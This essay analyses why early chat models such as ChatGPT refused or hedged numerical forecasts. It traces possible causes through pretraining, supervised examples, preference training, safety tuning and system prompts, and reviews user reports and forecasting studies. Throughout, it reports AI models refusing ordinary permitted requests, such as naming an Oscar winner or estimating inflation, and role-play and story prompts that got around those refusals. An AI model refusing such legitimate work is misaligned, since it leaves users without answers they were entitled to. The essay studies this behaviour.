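# Why early chat models were reluctant to give probabilities and numerical forecasts, and where in training the reluctance arose

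## What the reluctance was and where in training it could arise

A chat model is a program that learns to write from a very large collection of text and answers questions in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, in November 2022. From then until about 2024, people who asked chat models to predict an event often didn't get a prediction. Researchers who ran into this usually blamed safety training, human raters who liked cautious answers, or company policy. They mostly gave these explanations in a single sentence, without testing them.

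Asked "Will this bill pass by June?", a model could refuse, saying that it cannot predict the future. *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) reports that ChatGPT refused direct requests for economic forecasts. A model could also give a non-committal answer, with four paragraphs about the committee, the majority party and the calendar but nothing about whether the bill was likely to pass. Or it could give a hedged number, such as 45% when everything it had learned about bills of this kind pointed to something nearer 10%.

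Hedged numbers are the hardest of these to spot. A refusal is visible in a single answer, but a single forecast of 45% may be hedged or sincere, because some bills really do have a 45% chance of passing. Only a model's forecasts on many questions with known outcomes can show that its numbers sit too close to 50%.

Research on "abstention", the general term for a model's not answering, covers some of these cases. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats abstention as a spectrum and lists five ways a model can express it. Two resemble the cases above: offering several perspectives without a preference, and giving no concrete answer for lack of knowledge or certainty. None of the five covers giving a number that is too cautious. The paper also counts "expressing uncertainty" as a form of abstention, which fits factual questions better than forecasts, because a forecast such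 as "There is a 10% chance" expresses uncertainty and is still a complete answer.

### Reluctance and inability

A model may have a good reason to decline to give a forecast. Its training text stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and it has little or no information about later events. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. If someone asked GPT-4 about a bill introduced in 2023, the answer "I have no information about this bill" was true.

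A model could still give a probability without recent news. If one in ten bills of a certain kind becomes law, 10% is a sensible estimate from someone who has never heard of the particular bill. Forecasters call that proportion a base rate. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) includes a prompt for eliciting this sort of evidence from a model, with the example that few American presidents have chosen not to run for a second term.

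*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy of refusals with two relevant categories. "Knowledge cutoff" covers events that happened after the training text ends, and "unknown information" covers things nobody knows, such as whether an event will occur in the future. The taxonomy places both under "cannot" rather than "should not". That is reasonable when a question demands a definite yes or no, but not when it asks for a probability, because estimating the chance of an outcome doesn't require knowing it.

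Researchers can also look for a forecast that a language model does not state, using the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sempere (2023), in *Straightforwardly eliciting probabilities from GPT-3*, proposed asking the model a question, such as whether Vladimir Putin would be President of Russia at the end of 2023, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (2024) calls a number obtained this way an "implicit forecast" and a probability that the model states in its answer a "direct forecast".

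Comparing a model's implicit forecasts with its direct ones separates reluctance from inability fairly well. If the implicit forecasts track what later happens while the direct ones are all refusals or 50%, the model has the information but something keeps it out of the answer. If the implicit forecasts are no better than guessing, the model may not have had the information at all. Poor implicit forecasts are weaker evidence than good ones, though, because they can also result from flaws in the method, such as question wording that makes a model lean towards "No".

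### How a chat model is made

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts it to give the actual next token a higher probability. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) illustrates the task with the unfinished sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular habit of answering people. After "Will this bill pass by June?" it may produce an answer, a second question, or the rest of a newspaper column, because all of these follow such a sentence somewhere in its training text.

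Supervised fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model to answer prompts by imitating examples of good answers that people have written. OpenAI's most detailed public account from this period describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, and fine-tuned on roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers.

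Preference training follows. For some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers that models had written to the same prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From such pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. For each pair, training minimises

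$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 1, for instance, means that the reward model gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being the one a labeler would pick.

The chat model then practises on new prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards answers that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The quantity it maximises has two main parts:

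$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised model would write answer $y$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the model now in training. The subtracted term penalizes drift from the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. So phrasing the model learned from its supervised examples will tend to remain unless the reward model scores it noticeably below the alternatives.

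Labelers rank answers to a forecasting question before the outcome is known. If the question is whether a bill will pass by June, a labeler who sees "10%", "45%" and "it is difficult to say" can judge how reasonable each answer sounds, but cannot reward the one that turns out to be accurate.

Much of GPT-4's safety tuning happened during RLHF rather than in a separate stage at the end. OpenAI added safety-relevant prompts and an extra source of reward, for which GPT-4 itself used a written rubric to sort each answer into classes such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer that does not refuse. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for answering prompts known to be harmless. It also supplied more supervised examples in the areas it wanted to improve.

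After training, the model is built into a product. A developer can place instructions, called a system prompt or system message, ahead of the user's message, and the user of a website normally never sees them. The company can also filter questions and answers and monitor for abuse. OpenAI offers its leading models mainly through ChatGPT and a programming interface (API) on which other developers build their own software. It has publicly promised never to use ChatGPT's system messages to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose, which confirms that ChatGPT has them. Any behavior that comes from these additions is not in the trained model, and the company can change it overnight.

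### Measuring a stated probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

Suppose ten bills each have a 10% chance of passing, and exactly one passes. A forecaster who said 10% every time scores $(0.9^2 + 9\times 0.1^2)/10 = 0.09$. One who said 40% every time scores $(0.6^2 + 9\times 0.4^2)/10 = 0.18$, twice as bad. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 on any set of questions. If events happen with frequency $q$ and the forecaster says $p$ for all of them, the average score is $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$. The first term is uncertainty that a forecaster can't remove while giving every bill the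 same probability. The second is the penalty for hedging, and because it is a square, a small hedge adds almost nothing while a retreat to 50% can add a lot.

Measuring calibration alone will not catch every hedge. If half the events in a question set happen, a model that answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help the user tell which events are more likely. Refusals have no Brier score, so a researcher has to drop those questions or fill in some number. If a model refuses mainly on hard questions, dropping them makes it look better at forecasting than it is.

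### Five possible origins

Each stage could have produced the reluctance, and each would leave a different trace.

The reluctance could have started in pretraining. People in newspapers and forums often write that it is too early to say, and a model trained to imitate them may learn to do the same. In that case base models should show the reluctance too. This is hard to check, because a base model that continues a question with a newspaper column, rather than an answer, has not declined to answer. A fair test would measure the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No", or put several forecasting questions with numerical answers before the new one, so that a number is clearly the expected continuation. Later base models are harder to interpret because text collected after November 2022 may include answers that ChatGPT wrote, so a base model could have learned a chat model's phrases from them.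 A 2024 survey by Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention in pretraining.

If the reluctance comes from supervised examples, stock phrases should appear right after fine-tuning, before any preference training, and in much the same words whatever the question is about. Well-meant data could produce this pattern. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) collected 3,437 questions without definite answers, 659 of them in a category for the future "we cannot know". One example asks which stock will perform best over the next ten years. They fine-tuned models to reply to such questions with a formula that begins "The question may be unknown because". A model that learns this well treats the lack of a certain answer as the lack of any estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) also classes speculative questions about the coming decades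 as unanswerable, and holds that a model should ideally express uncertainty in response.

Both datasets date from May 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT's habit can't have begun with them. But they show that researchers at the time considered the habit good behaviour. Safety examples can also follow a fixed pattern. In the dataset that *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) analyses, most refusals open with a set phrase and then give a reason. How much such examples contribute is still poorly understood. In September 2026, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* described the way abstention develops from individual fine-tuning examples as underexplored.

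If raters' preference for caution caused the reluctance, models should hedge on all uncertain questions, not only forecasts, including why the Bronze Age kingdoms collapsed and which of two novels a reader would enjoy more. OpenAI gave its reviewers guidelines for a few categories and relied on the model to generalise from their feedback to everything else. If those reviewers liked careful answers, the reward model would have learned to score such answers highly on any subject. Hedging should also increase between the supervised model and the preference-trained one. A researcher with access to the reward model could test this directly by scoring a committed answer and a hedged one to the same harmless question. This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, though, because the same team of contractors supplied both the demonstrations and the rankings for InstructGPT, and their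 preference for caution could have influenced both.

If safety tuning was the cause, the reluctance should be patchier, concentrated in sensitive subjects such as finance, medicine, gambling and elections, and weak or absent when someone asks whether it will snow in Oslo before November. A convincing comparison would use questions of similar difficulty, because a share price may be harder to forecast than snow. The reason a model gives for refusing is poor evidence of the cause. The "should not" categories that von Recum and colleagues list, which include legal compliance, privacy and information hazards, do not cover forecasts as such, and a refusal caused by safety tuning could easily be worded as "I cannot predict the future".

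Product instructions are, in principle, the easiest source of reluctance to isolate. If they cause it, the same model should behave differently in the web product and through the API, where a developer can send a question without adding a system prompt. But a company may run a slightly different version of the model on its website, and answers vary from one attempt to the next. Von Recum and colleagues give refusals from this source their own category in their taxonomy, but they could collect few examples because most public training datasets contain no system messages.

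A company policy can reach the model through the guidelines for raters, the supervised examples, the rubric in safety tuning or the system prompt, so "company policy", a common explanation at the time, is not a separate sixth origin. Several origins may also act at once and reinforce each other. For example, if a few supervised examples contain a cautious phrase, preference training can reward it, and the model may then use it everywhere.

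The three forms of reluctance need not share a cause. A refusal is recognisable text that someone could have written as an example or rewarded under a rubric. A hedged number contains no such text, and it could come from raters who find 45% more reasonable than 10%, or from the way people write about chances. A prompt that stops a model from refusing may therefore still produce only "about 50%".

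## Reports from users and early forecasting tests

A teaching page from Metropolitan State University of Denver shows a ChatGPT conversation that seems to date from early 2023. The user asked who was most likely to win the NBA's Most Valuable Player award, and ChatGPT replied that, as an AI language model, it did not have the ability to predict the future. When the user then asked for an answer based on the season's statistics, ChatGPT repeated its disclaimer and described four leading players without choosing one.

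Lack of information doesn't explain the reply very well, because ChatGPT then gave every player's scoring average, including Kevin Durant's as of 15 February 2023. Its training text stopped in 2021, so it probably made these figures up. It also placed Durant at Brooklyn, which had already traded him to Phoenix. If training had made the model careful about gaps in its information, it should have been careful about the averages too.

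*This ChatGPT Prompt Predicts the Future for Any Topic, Says Coinbase Director* (Notariya, 1 May 2023) reported that ChatGPT also avoided giving a forecast when users asked whether Bitcoin would hit $100,000 in 2030, answering, "As an AI language model, I cannot predict the future with complete accuracy." Conor Grogan, a director at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, got a number by telling ChatGPT that it was "JAMES", a participant in a market on yes-or-no outcomes whose job was to judge how likely each statement was to come true. ChatGPT then put the chance at 65%, with "medium confidence".

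It isn't clear how reliable that 65% was. Grogan claimed, according to the news site Today in the Markets, that he had run the prompt 100 times on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and that the standard deviation was mostly below 10%. A Twitter user whom Notariya quotes got answers ranging from 10% to 50% on cryptocurrency questions in ten attempts. If that user's experience was typical, the model had no settled estimate to give when it refused.

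The phrase "as an AI language model" appears in both the basketball and the Bitcoin replies. It makes sense only when a chatbot says it, so few people would have written it in the newspapers and forums that models learn from in pretraining. The wording almost certainly came from a later stage of training. The caution itself may have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning could have added only the phrase.

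By the summer, technology sites were listing forecasts among the things ChatGPT would not do. BGR's *4 things ChatGPT refuses to do, and one it simply can't do* (2023) suggested that prediction might need too much computing power and that a model able to do it could be dangerous to release. Digital Trends' *Here are 11 things that ChatGPT will refuse to do* attributed the refusals to limited training data and OpenAI's fear of liability. Neither site gave evidence. The computing explanation is hard to believe, since Grogan's prompt got forecasts from the same product in an ordinary reply.

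Like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were reluctant to give a numerical forecast in one early test. Before the February 2024 Super Bowl, Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT, Claude and Bard to predict the Super Bowl result* described giving the three chatbots team statistics and news. All three picked the Kansas City Chiefs. They objected when the reporter asked for a final score, but gave one after some "pestering". An exact score is nearly always wrong, so there was more reason to object to predicting one than to picking a winner. The objections also can't have reflected a very firm rule, since persistence overcame them.

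### Getting numbers through the API

About six weeks after GPT-4's release, Scott Alexander wrote in *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that he expected GPT-4 to avoid forecasting. If asked to play a prediction market, he wrote, it would "probably" produce "boring boilerplate" about the uncertainty of the future and the irresponsibility of speculating. He did not report testing this expectation by asking GPT-4 any forecasting questions, and the study he was introducing was of a much older model.

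In the comments, readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed to a bot that had already been sending questions to GPT-4 through the API since 19 March and using the replies to bet on Manifold, a site where users write their own questions and bet play money on the outcomes. The bot posted its reasoning with every bet. It had two profitable spells but was losing money by late April. Even so, GPT-4 was evidently taking sides on the questions. The readers did not describe the bot's prompt, so it is unclear how insistent the prompt had to be.

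Nuño Sempere had obtained probabilities from GPT-3 in February 2023 and mentioned no refusals at all. His comparison of "Yes" and "No" tokens could not have produced one, because it ignores whatever the model would go on to write. But Sempere also tried asking for a number in words. He ended a question about Putin with "Probability in %:" and let GPT-3 continue. The results were poor, so he put a worked example in front of the question, about the chance of a schism in the Catholic Church in 2023:

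- Some 40 schisms in 2,000 years make 2% a year, and four in the last century make 4%, so the starting estimate is 3%.
- Tension between the German church and Rome raises it to 5%.

This helped somewhat. Sempere still found the probabilities "quite mediocre" and gave up on improving them.

Sempere did not specify in his post which GPT-3 model he used, and OpenAI offered both base and instruction-tuned models under that name. A month earlier, for *Can GPT-3 produce new ideas?* (2023), he had compared ChatGPT with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. He found both models bland, but text-davinci-003 "less censored", and recommended it over ChatGPT. He may well have used it again in February. If he did, instruction training alone was not enough to make a model refuse forecasts.

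That would be a useful result, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. His prompts also made a refusal unlikely, because almost the only sensible continuation after "Probability in %:" is a number. A fair comparison would ask text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT the same plainly worded question.

### GPT-4 on 5,000 Manifold questions

In November 2023 the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2023) published a much larger test in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, using 5,000 Manifold questions that had resolved after 1 January 2022, which the post gives as GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. The prompt called GPT-4 an expert "superforecaster", a term for people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It asked for the probability that each question would resolve as true and a category such as sports or science. GPT-4 had to return a number between 0 and 1 "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES",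 using the base rate if it could not answer. It also had to record its answers through a function called make_predictions, in effect a form with a space for each number.

The post shows a sample of 24 answers. Eleven are exactly 0.5, and only two fall outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7. Not all eleven are examples of hedging. Three of the questions have no content ("test question", "stonk" and "hmmmm {i}"), and whether the cryptocurrency Litecoin will close higher tomorrow than today is close to a coin toss. One commenter objected that many of the others were about people only Manifold's regulars would know, so 0.5 was a fair answer from an outsider. That defence is weaker for the question of whether the US Food and Drug Administration would approve over-the-counter birth control by the end of February 2023, which also got 0.5.

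The fallback instruction makes these answers even harder to interpret. If GPT-4 treated 0.5 as the base rate for any yes-or-no question, it gave 0.5 for every question it would otherwise have declined, and those answers look the same as actual estimates of 0.5.

Across the full set, GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it put at 20% happened about 35 to 40% of the time, and events it put at 80% happened about 60 to 75% of the time. Suppose that the true frequency in the 20% group was 37.5%. The average Brier score for those questions is then

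$$0.375\times 0.625+(0.2-0.375)^2\approx 0.265$$

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 that GPT-4 would have scored by saying 50% every time. On these questions more hedging would have helped it.

The sample suggests that GPT-4 often gave a probability of 0.5 and that its other forecasts were too extreme. This doesn't fit well with the idea that chat training simply pulled every number towards the middle. If it had, events that GPT-4 put at 20% should have happened less than 20% of the time.

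Calibration also varied by subject. It was good for sports and terrible for questions that GPT-4 had classed as "personal", such as whether the person asking would have taken a charity pledge by July. GPT-4 could know nothing about most of those people. The breakdown is noisy, though, because dynomight split the 5,000 questions into 320 groups of about 16. Another commenter wondered whether GPT-4 had picked up some news from after its cutoff, which dynomight had no way to check. But leaked answers should have made the forecasts look better, so they are an unlikely cause of the overconfidence.

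The capital letters in the prompt are also indirect evidence of reluctance. People don't usually write "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" unless they have had trouble getting an answer, or expect to. Schoenegger and Park (2023) also had to write a prompt that would get numbers out of GPT-4, for a tournament that ran from July to October. But a programmer might use dynomight's wording simply because a script needs a number in every row. And since dynomight did not report a run with a milder prompt, the test cannot show how many of the 5,000 questions GPT-4 would have declined if the prompt had allowed it.

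### Missing answers from twelve models

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) kept track of missing answers in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they asked twelve models 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, three times each. They collected 1,007 forecasts from these 1,116 requests, so 109, just under 10%, are missing. The paper gives reasons for the gaps but does not give the number missing for each model.

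| Models | Reason for missing forecasts |
|---|---|
| Falcon-180B, PaLM 2 | Technical problems |
| Coral (Command), Qwen-7B-Chat | Declined certain questions, presumably because of content restrictions |
| Bard | Google changed the underlying model, so the researchers stopped collecting |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 with Bing, Claude 2, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, Llama-2-70B, Solar-0-70B, Mistral-7B-Instruct | No missing forecasts mentioned |

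Refusals therefore explain only some of the 109 missing forecasts, and apparently none of those from the best-known models. In a second study with the same questions and a longer prompt, GPT-4 and Claude 2 supplied all 372 forecasts that Schoenegger and colleagues requested, so Alexander's expectation did not hold under these conditions.

The conditions favoured getting forecasts, however. The prompt told each of the twelve models it was a superforecaster who predicts events "even though you cannot know the answer", which pre-empted the usual excuse. The researchers recorded a refusal only after several failed attempts, so a model that refused twice and then complied was not counted as refusing. Once a model had answered a question, they kept asking until they had all three forecasts.

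All the requests went through websites rather than APIs, so any system prompts that OpenAI or Anthropic used there applied. Any such prompts evidently did not stop GPT-4 or Claude 2 from giving a probability when asked in this way, but they might have encouraged the models to refuse casual requests. For Coral and Qwen, "content restrictions" is the researchers' guess, and it could mean either a website filter or something the model had learned in training.

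Coral also had the worst average Brier score of the twelve, 0.38. A forecaster who always stays between 40% and 60% cannot score worse than 0.36, so Coral must have made some forecasts outside that range that were badly wrong. Coral declined some questions but gave confident forecasts on others, which is a reason not to treat refusals and hedged numbers as a single habit.

### Selection and changing versions

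The anecdotes show that refusals happened, on subjects as different as basketball and Bitcoin, but not how often, because people share refusals that annoy or amuse them and rarely share ordinary answers. In most of the anecdotes, the user also doesn't say whether ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Even careful researchers had trouble testing the same model throughout a study. During their three-month study, Schoenegger and colleagues switched to the "Classic" version of GPT-4 on 6 November because OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 2 became Claude 2.1 on 21 November, and they dropped Bard on 6 December. Two users who disagreed about whether a chatbot would make predictions could therefore both have been right about the version they had used.

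These observers saw only finished products, so they could not tell whether a stock reply came from supervised examples, preference training or a system message. None of them asked one fixed model the same plain question many times and counted the refusals. Pham and Cunningham (2024) did this for the Oscars in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, a later version of their paper on storytelling prompts.

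## Experiments that changed only how the question was asked

Pham and Cunningham, two economists at Baylor University, ran their trials in the spring of 2023, when the training text of both ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 stopped at September 2021. They could therefore ask for predictions of events in 2022 and check the answers immediately. They asked each question with a direct prompt, which requested a forecast, and a narrative prompt, which requested a scene set in the future in which a character states the outcome as fact. Two research assistants with separate accounts each entered every prompt 50 times into each model, giving 100 answers per prompt from each model.

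### Naming an Oscar winner

The Oscar trials ran from 1 April to 4 May 2023. The direct prompt listed the nominees in a category and asked ChatGPT which was most likely to win at the 2022 ceremony, given the buzz around them and the pattern of earlier years. It did not ask for a probability. The narrative prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony as the presenter reads out the same nominees, ending with the announcement of the winner.

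| Category and winner | Model | Direct: no pick | Direct: several names | Direct: winner | Narrative: winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor, Will Smith | ChatGPT-3.5 | 28% | 55% | 17% | 80% |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 48% | 26% | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | ChatGPT-3.5 | not stated | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 34% | 34% | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | ChatGPT-3.5 | 39% | not stated | 34% | 73% |
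| | ChatGPT-4 | 43% | not stated | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress, Jessica Chastain | ChatGPT-3.5 | not stated | not stated | 0% | 0% |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 40% | not stated | 13% | 42% |

The paper leaves it slightly unclear whether ChatGPT-4's 34% for Best Supporting Actor applies to each kind of non-answer or to both together. A fifth category, Best Picture, had ten nominees instead of five. ChatGPT-3.5 never picked the winner, *CODA*, with either prompt, while ChatGPT-4 picked it in 2% of direct trials and 18% of stories.

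Best Actor is the most informative category. In 74 of the 100 direct trials, ChatGPT-4 failed to settle on one actor. In the other 26, it named Smith 19 times and Denzel Washington seven times. With the narrative prompt, it never declined to pick, gave several names only three times, and otherwise always chose Smith. So ChatGPT-4 favoured Smith but usually didn't name him when asked directly. Neither ignorance nor a filter that blocks every question of a certain kind can explain this, because the same direct prompt sometimes did get his name.

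When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 named a single actor in only 17 trials, correctly choosing Smith each time. In the stories it chose him 80 times. The increase came from a drop in non-answers, from 83 to at most 20, rather than from better picks.

For Best Actress, however, ChatGPT-3.5 named Kristen Stewart in 68% of direct trials and Olivia Colman in 69% of stories, and neither won. The narrative prompt changed the answer itself, so a name in a story is not always one the model withheld when asked directly.

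The reluctance was uneven within the same category. ChatGPT-3.5 committed to one actress in at least 68% of direct trials and to one actor, Smith, in 17%, although the two prompts differed only in the award and the names. Having an obvious favourite may not explain the difference, since Pham and Cunningham note that people regarded Smith as a strong contender throughout 2021.

The stories may not have been real forecasts. A hundred correct answers out of a hundred for Kotsur, six months ahead, looks suspicious, and some text from after September 2021 may have reached the training data. Pham and Cunningham checked for this by asking about things nobody could have predicted from the earlier text, including lottery numbers and the last four teams in a college basketball tournament. Both models failed every time, so the training data probably didn't cover 2022 broadly, but it could still have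 included a few articles about the Oscars. The order of the names may also have helped, because the prompt listed Kotsur first and the other four nominees alphabetically after him.

None of this weakens the finding about refusals. If ChatGPT-4 had read that Smith won, its failure to name him in most direct trials would be even harder to explain by a lack of information.

### Refusing every request for economic figures

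Between 11 May and 9 June 2023 the assistants moved on to inflation and unemployment. The paper quotes two direct prompts, one for both rates in every month from September 2021 to June 2022, and one for US inflation, unemployment and economic growth by the end of the second quarter of 2022. Neither model gave a figure in any of its 100 trials.

Both gave figures in stories. The most successful narrative prompt was a request for a scene in which Jerome Powell, chairman of the Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 and reads out the unemployment and inflation rates month by month. ChatGPT-4's unemployment figures followed the real decline over the year, and their range included the true rate in every month. Its inflation figures varied much more. For October 2021, one month after its training text ended, they ran from 2.5% at the 5th percentile to 6.25% at the 95th.

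The figures also depended on who was speaking. When the speaker was an unnamed economist lecturing to undergraduates, the range of ChatGPT-4's inflation figures included the actual rate for only four months. Pham and Cunningham then added to the Powell prompt that Russia had invaded Ukraine and that the United States and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. ChatGPT-4's inflation estimates fell slightly and became less accurate, though most forecasters would have raised theirs in response to this news.

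The economic stories are therefore weaker evidence of a withheld forecast than the Best Actor trials. ChatGPT-4 could write an inflation rate for a month it had no data on. But if it wrote one set of rates for Powell and another for a professor, it may have been composing a plausible speech for each of them without basing either on an estimate of its own. In that case, refusing the direct question would have withheld little.

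### Did OpenAI throttle predictions?

Pham and Cunningham suspected that OpenAI had "throttled" ChatGPT's willingness to predict. OpenAI's usage policies restrict tailored financial advice, high-stakes automated decisions and help with real-money gambling. Pham and Cunningham argue that if ChatGPT forecast well, people would immediately use it for all three, so OpenAI had a motive to hold it back. They accept that prediction itself doesn't break the policies, but suggest that both models refused the economic questions completely because those came closer to a breach.

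The difference between the two subjects does support the safety-tuning explanation. Safety tuning should produce more refusals on sensitive subjects, and the economic questions got only refusals while the Oscar questions got a mixture. However, the form of the answer changed along with the subject. The Oscar prompt listed five names, and a model could reply with any one of them. The first economic prompt asked for twenty separate figures, and the second asked for three national statistics without giving any options. A model trained not to make up statistics for dates after its knowledge cutoff could have refused both economic prompts without any rule about finance.

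Two further prompts, which Pham and Cunningham did not run, would have helped to separate these explanations. One would ask whether inflation in June 2022 would be above or below 5%, which keeps the subject but makes the answer a simple choice. The other would ask for each nominee's percentage chance of winning an Oscar. If refusals depended on the subject, the inflation question would still have drawn them. If they depended on the format, the Oscar question would have drawn more refusals than before.

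The policy explanation fits the Oscar refusals badly. A guess about Best Actor isn't financial advice. People do bet on the Oscars, but a restriction on gambling would apply equally to Best Actress, where ChatGPT-3.5 usually named someone. The dates are also a problem because Pham and Cunningham cite the usage policies as of April 2024, almost a year after the trials.

Even if OpenAI did want fewer predictions, these trials can't show how it reduced them. The assistants typed their questions into ChatGPT rather than using the API, so a hidden system message could have caused some or all of the refusals. The paper also counts the refusals without quoting any, so readers can't tell whether ChatGPT mentioned its knowledge cutoff, warned against financial decisions or repeated the same sentence about the future each time. A stock sentence shared by the Oscar and inflation replies would have suggested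 a common source.

### The repeat in May 2024

Pham and Cunningham repeated the experiment a year later and added the results to the later version of their paper. By then ChatGPT-4's training text extended to December 2023, so it could answer the questions from memory. ChatGPT-3.5's training text ended in January 2022, two months before the ceremony, so it still had to predict the answers.

For Best Actor, ChatGPT-3.5 now named Will Smith in every direct trial, up from 17% in 2023. For Best Actress, it picked Chastain in 52% of direct trials, up from none in 2023. The extra months of training text could account for some of this, since they may have included early awards and speculation about the nominees. But for Best Picture, the model named a single film in almost all trials and was still wrong every time.

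Whatever had produced the non-answers about Best Actor was therefore gone, or much weaker, by May 2024. That counts against any fixed obstacle in the way language models work. It is unclear what changed, because OpenAI had updated the model and may have rewritten the product's instructions during the same year. It is also unknown whether ChatGPT would still have refused direct prompts for the economic figures, which was the most striking result of 2023. Pham and Cunningham reported only narrative prompts for those figures this time because, they said, these had consistently done better.

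ChatGPT-4 named *CODA* in every story but in only 2% of direct trials, even though its training text by then covered the ceremony. Perhaps it followed the request to weigh the "buzz" around the nominees literally and answered as someone would have before the ceremony. If so, a model can fail to give information it learned in training merely because the prompt asks for a prediction instead of a fact.

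### Does telling a story improve the forecast?

Pham and Cunningham also suggested, as an alternative to their policy explanation, that something about storytelling itself might make a model's predictions more accurate. They connected this loosely with hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts with confidence. They wrote that they could not decide between the two explanations because they had studied only OpenAI's models, which were all subject to the same terms of service.

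A simpler problem is that the narrative prompt changed two things at once. It moved the question into fiction and required the scene to end with the presenter announcing a winner, so the model could not follow the prompt without naming someone. The direct prompt had no such requirement, although Pham and Cunningham could easily have added "Reply with one name only". Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the fiction. Other tests from 2023 suggest that a firm instruction was often enough, since dynomight's forced-answer prompt got probabilities from GPT-4 without a story.

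The story format had mixed effects on the accuracy of the Oscar predictions. It did not improve ChatGPT-3.5's picks for Best Actor. When asked directly about Best Actress, ChatGPT-4 chose Stewart, Colman or Chastain in 59 trials, and Chastain in 13 of those (22%). In the stories, Chastain won 42% of the time. Ending the refusals would not by itself have produced that increase, unless ChatGPT-4 had mostly refused in trials where it would otherwise have chosen Chastain.

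Models from several companies provide a better test. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, put 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024 to twelve newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Lu used APIs, supplied summaries of recent news with every question, and collected five forecasts from each model. The direct prompt asked the model to act as a superforecaster, start from base rates, weigh the evidence and give a probability. The narrative prompt asked for a short film script, set the day after the outcome was due, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and state the probability their models had given.

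On the main set of 334 questions, eleven of the twelve models had better Brier scores with the direct prompt, while one of Alibaba's two Qwen models did very slightly better with the script. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 with the direct prompt and 0.199 with the script, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 0.181 and 0.235. GPT-4o, the model closest to the GPT-4 that Pham and Cunningham used, hardly changed (0.188 and 0.194). On the remaining 130 questions, for which Lu had gathered the news on the day each question opened, both Qwen models did better with the script and the other ten did worse.

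Lu's comparison is also confounded by length. The script had to be under 150 words, whereas the direct prompt encouraged pages of reasoning, and a model that reasons in its answer will do worse under a word limit. But that can't be the whole explanation, because o3 reasons before it starts writing its answer, and its score worsened by more than most models' scores did.

The details of the script also mattered. Lu had to insist that the forecasters' models are never wrong, because otherwise the two men sometimes discussed how they had got the prediction wrong. The story got both Claude Sonnet models to state probabilities, but these could still be far too cautious. Events to which their scripts gave about 50% happened about 80% of the time, even though the instruction might be expected to push probabilities towards 0 and 100%.

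These results make it unlikely that framing a question as fiction generally improves forecasts, at least in models that answer direct questions. The narrative prompt may have looked so good in 2023 mainly because the direct prompt so often got no answer. But Lu did not rerun the Oscar questions and gave the models news that ChatGPT had lacked, so part of the 2023 result could still be a real effect of storytelling on older models.

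Lu reports very few unanswered questions. The two DeepSeek models did not answer nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan, a politically sensitive subject, which Lu attributes to censorship in DeepSeek's official API. Lu mentions no other gaps. By contrast, ChatGPT's refusals in 2023 had extended to film awards.

### Thirty-eight ways of asking for a probability

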